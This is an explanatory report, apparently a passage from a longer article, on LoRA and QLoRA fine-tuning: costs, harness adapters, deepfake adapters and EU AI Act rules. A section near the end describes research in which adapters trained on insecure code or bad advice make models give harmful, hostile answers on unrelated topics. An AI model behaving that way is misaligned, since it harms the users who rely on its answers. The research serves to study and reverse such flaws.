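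Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington published QLoRA in May 2023. It compresses the frozen weights, which take up memory that LoRA doesn't reduce. QLoRA stores each base weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values, spaced to fit the bell-shaped distribution that weights usually have. Each small block of weights also gets a scaling factor. When the software needs a matrix, it expands the 4-bit values to 16 bits, multiplies, and discards the expanded copy. A and B stay at higher precision so that training can still make fine adjustments.

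A model with 65 billion weights occupies 130 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 33 GB at 4 bits, which leaves room for training on a single 48 GB GPU. Dettmers and colleagues estimated that ordinary full fine-tuning of this model would need more than 780 GB. QLoRA makes training slower because the software has to expand the weights again at every step.

Microsoft's Azure cloud service uses LoRA when customers fine-tune OpenAI's models. Microsoft also used LoRA in Phi-4-multimodal, a small model it released in February 2025. Its language model stays frozen, and separate LoRA adapters let it take images and speech as input, a use the 2021 paper does not discuss.

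People now publish many adapters for new open-weight models. Hugging Face has listed 56 for Qwen3.8-27B, a count shown alongside *qwen38-et adapters*, by the user pertai. The count excludes private adapters, so actual use is certainly higher. Pertai trained three adapters for Estonian and reports a score of 85.3% on the project's own test of 200 tasks, compared with 81.7% for a GPT model and 84.3% for a Gemini model. Those gaps are small for 200 tasks, but a hobbyist's adapter performed about as well as much larger commercial systems in one language. Pertai also warns that compressing the adapted model to 4 bits measurably degrades it.

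Some developers release only the adapter. Bad Theory Labs calls *BTL-3* (2026) a coding model, but the download contains just the LoRA matrices, so users have to download Qwen3.6-27B separately.

### What customization costs in 2026

A model of this size can now be fine-tuned on one good consumer graphics card. The *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* from Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, lists the memory requirement for Qwen3.8-27B as 24 GB with QLoRA and more than 36 GB with LoRA. The LoRA figure is a loose minimum, since the uncompressed weights alone take 54 GB. By the rule of thumb, full fine-tuning would need about 430 GB. Unsloth also points users to Kaggle, a Google service that offers 30 free hours on two older GPUs. Unsloth's sample script updates both attention and MLP layers at rank 16, in line with the later research on which layers matter.

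Larger models still need a data center, and Thinking Machines Lab rents out that capacity through its Tinker service. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported its launch on October 1, 2025, two days after the company published its research on when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Customers write the training procedure and Tinker runs it on the company's processors. Every run trains a LoRA adapter, at rank 32 by default. Huynh gives an economic reason for the restriction, since one copy of the base model in memory can serve many customers at once. Customers can download their adapter in PEFT's format and run it elsewhere.

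Tinker charges by the token. These were some of its rates in November 2026, from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*:

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Training, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | $0.74 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | $1.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.10 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 |

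The second and fourth models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so the 35-billion-weight model costs less to train than the 27-billion-weight one. The prices follow the computation the base model requires, as the count above would predict, and the adapter adds little to it. Training Qwen3.8-27B on 50 million tokens costs about $205.

Huynh works for Beam, which rents out GPUs by the second and so competes with Tinker. Huynh estimates that in July 2026 a rented GPU could train an 8-billion-weight model for about $0.09 per million tokens if it was never idle, while Tinker charged $0.40. Huynh puts the break-even point at 40 to 50% use, but at those two prices it would be about 23%. Tinker may still cost less for someone who runs short experiments and spends most of the day reading the results.

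Reinforcement learning costs more than these training rates alone, because the model has to generate many answers for each adjustment. Tinker charges $5.60 per million tokens that Qwen3.8-27B generates, which is more than it charges to train on them. In July 2026 the company raised its training prices by about 10% and its generation prices by about 50%.

### Harness adapters

In November 2026 Hugging Face used LoRA to fit Qwen3.8-27B to three harnesses, the programs that let a language model work as an agent. A harness offers the model tools such as reading a file or running a command, carries out its choices and feeds back the results. Harnesses differ in their tools and formats, and a model may handle one better than another. Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) presents separate adapters for pi, OpenCode and Hermes Agent.

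The adapter for pi has rank 32 and updates all the attention and MLP matrices, according to Local Model Watch's *「Qwen3.8-27B-pi-adapted」コード・端末操作特化LoRAアダプター* (2026). Hugging Face trained it by reinforcement learning inside the harness, rewarding the model for correct solutions to programming and command-line tasks, with a small bonus for using tools efficiently. An add-on blocked harmful tool calls during training. The team planned 1,000 training steps but stopped after 191 and released the version from step 160. The team also combined the adapters for the three harnesses into a single "super adapter", according to 林's *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成* (2026).

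On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the score with pi rose from 39% to 55%. らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), quoting the announcement, reports that average use fell from 2,900 tokens per task to 1,500. The improvement is unlikely to be luck. In a paired comparison on 86 tasks, the adapted model solved 16 that the base model had failed and failed only 2 that the base model had solved. The gain was the same size on the 68 tasks that the team had not used to choose the released version. On 51 hard software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the score rose from 39.2% to 64.7%.

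Both comparisons switched off the base model's "thinking", the long reasoning it can write before it acts. With thinking at its highest setting, the unmodified model scored 54.2% on Terminal-Bench and 64.7% on the repair tasks, nearly the same as the adapted model. Adding thinking to the adapted model helped little. So the adapter seems to have helped the model do without long reasoning more than it helped it solve problems it couldn't solve before. This still saves money, because the median Terminal-Bench task took 3,700 generated tokens with the adapter and 16,500 with thinking. (These medians evidently count tokens differently from the averages in the announcement.) In one repair task, the base model without thinking repeated its searches until it hit the limit of 100 steps, while the adapted model found the fault, edited the code and passed the tests in 8 tool calls.

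Training for a harness can also make a model worse. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) describes using QLoRA to train an earlier Qwen model on about 1,600 recorded solutions, most of them from stronger models. With the pi harness, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 42.7% to 28.1%. A second version, trained on recordings that included the stronger models' reasoning, scored 40.5%. With a different harness, OpenHands, a first adapter gained 10 points and a second lost that gain. The developer ran each test only once and gave the second pi version one hour per task, compared with three for the base model, so that version's small deficit means little. The first version's drop of nearly 15 points is harder to dismiss. The results may differ so much from Hugging Face's because Hugging Face's adapter learned from its own attempts inside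 the harness, whereas this one imitated other models' recordings.

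## What cheap customization changed for safety, research and law

People often credit LoRA with the spread of custom models. How much credit it deserves depends on whether cost was holding people back, whether LoRA removed that cost, and whether another method would have removed it anyway.

### How much of the spread LoRA caused

People can't customize a model without its weights, and LoRA spread widely only after open-weight models came out in 2022 and 2023.

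*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, tracked customized image generators that depict real people. Uploads to Civitai, a site for sharing such models, jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a new open-weight image generator. LoRA was already three years old. Hawkins and colleagues still consider efficient fine-tuning the main driver of the rise, because 80% of the models were tagged "LoRA". But that share can't show what people would have done without LoRA.

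LoRA saves more memory on larger models. The part of the early Stable Diffusion models that people usually fine-tune has about 0.9 billion weights. By the rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion weights, full fine-tuning takes about 14 GB of memory, which a good gaming card already had in 2022. For these models, LoRA mainly made the files small enough to share by the thousand. Flux has 12 billion weights, so full fine-tuning would take about 190 GB, far more than any consumer card has.

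Even with LoRA, the uncompressed weights of Flux fill a 24 GB graphics card before training starts, so home users also needed to compress them. Training a compressed model requires something like LoRA, which provides a small set of precise weights to train while the compressed ones stay frozen.

Other methods were also candidates for that role. Adapter layers, introduced in 2019, can also be added to a compressed model. Training only GPT-3's bias terms came within 2.5 points of full fine-tuning on database queries. Two methods from August 2022, textual inversion and DreamBooth, could already teach an image generator a new subject from a handful of pictures. Textual inversion trains only the vector for a new word, which limits what it can learn. DreamBooth originally retrained the model and produced a file of several gigabytes.

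Customization would probably have spread without LoRA, but more slowly and with bigger files or worse results. The release of open weights mattered more, because no fine-tuning method could have replaced it.

### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

Cheap fine-tuning can weaken the safety training of open-weight models. Someone who downloads one can train it at home on any data. The developer sees neither the data nor the result, and can't take the model back.

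With hosted fine-tuning, customers send their data to a provider, which trains and runs the customized model on its own servers. The provider can screen the data, test the result, monitor its use and close the account. When the base model is private, as OpenAI's leading models are, the customer never gets a working copy. Tinker gives its operator less control, because customers can download their adapters and attach them to public base models. The operator can refuse a training run, but it can't withdraw an adapter once a customer has downloaded it.

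A site that hosts AI models protects people only if it uses its power to moderate them. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test by the European nonprofit AI Forensics of image-editing tools hosted on Hugging Face. Seven of the nine most popular tools complied with a plain request to undress a woman in a picture, which Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse to do. Only 3% of the Hugging Face tools the group audited had any moderation. Users of these tools don't have to train anything, so removing every adapter made to depict a particular person would not end this kind of abuse.

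### Deepfake adapters

In the Oxford study, Hawkins and colleagues counted the models published for making deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. They first collected the records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

They then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads. They read each name and description and judged whether the creator meant the model to depict a real person. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images.

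| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants that depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Of these, variants that depict a woman | 773 (95%) | 1,233 (97%) |

Women were the targets of 96% of the deepfake models across the two families. Most targets of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models were actors or musicians, but the celebrity tag also covered little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes, and some creators reported using as few as 20 pictures, so anyone with a modest number of photographs online is a possible target.

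The number of these models made for sexual images is harder to establish. About 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The download figures don't show how many images people made, since one downloaded model can produce any number of images or none. The study also left out models that people share privately, so its count of deepfake models is a minimum.

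*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, a separate study of more than 230,000 models on Civitai, supports the general finding. It reports a disproportionate rise in sexual content and a significant number of models that imitate real people.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites ban the most active uploaders. One user had posted 975 of the celebrity models, less than 3% of the total, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one. Rules on the models themselves would cover more of them. Hugging Face already prohibited content that depicts people without their consent, though it still hosted almost 200 deepfake models. Civitai policed mainly the example images on its pages, so a model with innocuous examples could stay up. Civitai stopped hosting models of real people in May 2025, a change noted in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake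 image generators*, but copies that users had already downloaded still work.

### Models with a deliberate flaw

LoRA has also helped researchers who study how AI models go wrong. They often need a model with a known flaw, which they call a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. With LoRA, they can train the flaw into a small adapter. Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly, so any difference between the two must come from the adapter.

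Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, through OpenAI's hosted service, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. They also trained open-weight models with rank-32 LoRA adapters, but the effect was weaker, even in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the open model that showed it most clearly.

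Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues measured the Qwen model that June and found that only about 6% of its answers were misaligned, while a third were incoherent, which made the effect awkward to study. They built models better suited to studying it by training on bad advice in a narrow area, such as reckless financial tips. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. It also appeared with full fine-tuning, so it isn't a side effect of LoRA.

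Turner and colleagues then reduced the adapter to rank 1 and applied it to a single MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At rank 1, Ax is a single number, so the adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector. The adapter has about 19,000 weights, compared with more than 14 billion in the model, but it still made the model misaligned on unrelated questions. Researchers can record Ax for every token to see when the adapter acts most strongly.

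A tiny adapter can have a large effect on its layer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the usual rank-1 setup, in which α is 256, so the software multiplies BAx by 256. In the paper's rank-32 setup, which adapts all the target matrices, α is 64 and the standard multiplier would be 2. The rank-1 result shows that one direction can be enough to cause the flaw, but not that a small change in that direction would be enough.

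A model organism is useful only if its lessons carry over to other models. Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding of intruder dimensions showed that LoRA can change the weights differently than full fine-tuning does, so the mechanism in a rank-1 model might not appear in other models. Soligo, Turner and colleagues have some evidence that it does carry over. They took a direction associated with misalignment from one model's internal activity and removed it from models with larger adapters or different training data. Misaligned behavior fell sharply in those models too.

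Other researchers study whether further training can undo the damage. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes merging a misaligned rank-32 adapter into the base model, then attaching a new adapter and training it on good examples from a chosen subject and task. Each misalignment run took 20 to 75 minutes on one data-center GPU, so a small team can train dozens of flawed models and vary one condition at a time. *An Emergent Mirage* trains both of its adapter setups in three consecutive rounds to test how robust misalignment and its reversal are.

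### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If every fine-tuned version counted as a new model, hobbyists who made an adapter would have the same duties as the company that built the base model.

Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a company or person that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the EU AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models). The guidelines presume such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that even then, the modifier's duties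 cover only the modification. The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider, whose later fine-tuning remains part of the same model.

A LoRA run would have to be enormous to reach a third. Counting each multiplication and the addition that comes with it, full training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and LoRA takes about four. Training a model with N weights on T tokens therefore takes about 6NT operations, and a LoRA run on t tokens takes about 4Nt. The run crosses the threshold when

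4Nt > 6NT / 3, or t > T/2

The size of the model cancels out, so a LoRA user has to train on more than half as many tokens as the base model saw in its original training. The largest runs by Biderman and colleagues used 20 billion tokens, 1% of the 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama-2-7B.

Developers often don't disclose how much computation they used. According to the law firm Freshfields, substitute thresholds apply to modifiers who can't estimate it. These are a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The guidelines' annex describes estimates of computation based on either the model's architecture or the hardware, and both are easy to make for LoRA.

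| What is counted | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA run on Qwen3.8-27B with 50 million tokens | 4 × 27 billion × 50 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 75-minute misalignment run on one H100 GPU at peak speed | 4,500 seconds × 10¹⁵ per second | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Substitute threshold without systemic risk | 10²³ ÷ 3 | 3.3 × 10²² |

Both runs fall short of the lower threshold by a factor of more than 6,000. Reaching it with Qwen3.8-27B would take about 310 billion tokens and cost roughly $1.3 million at Tinker's rates.

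Computation is a reasonable test of who should write technical documentation, but a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. The misalignment experiments used a tiny fraction of the threshold computation, yet changed behavior far outside the training topic. It is unclear how much room the rules leave for such cases. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case assessment, in which the one-third figure only creates a presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above one third.

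### The ban on nudification systems

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has also banned certain systems regardless of how much computation went into them. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced the ban, which covers child sexual abuse material and sexual or intimate content made without consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the detailed terms. For adults, the ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It excludes cartoonish depictions and nudes that don't show an identifiable person.

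A provider may not offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. The ban also covers general image tools if they lack adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". Users break the ban only if they use a system for the prohibited purpose. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

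These rules are hard to apply to adapters, because the ban covers AI systems and an adapter is a file that does nothing without its base model. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, written for a Swedish digital-rights foundation, Alexandersson (2026) argues that someone who trains a LoRA adapter to undress people is the provider of a banned system and may not share it in the EU. But Alexandersson also says it isn't obvious that the ban covers distributing model weights in the same way as offering a finished system.

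The developer of the base model is probably not responsible for what other people's adapters produce if training an adapter is a "significant technical modification", but may be if a 15-minute run is too minor to count. Neither the ban nor the recital that explains it settles whether such a run counts. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

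The ban will be hardest to enforce on home computers. Alexandersson says it covers private individuals too, but the AI Act's duties for users don't apply to people whose activity is purely personal and non-professional. National criminal law is therefore more likely to apply to them. The Commission sent its first requests for information to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta, not to the sites where people share adapters.

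A separate EU directive on child sexual abuse may address adapters more directly. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, a network of hotlines that receive reports of child sexual abuse material, says that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the directive in June 2026. The revised rules cover AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce such material, which seems to include a customized base model. The EU must still formally adopt the directive, and member states must then write it into national law.
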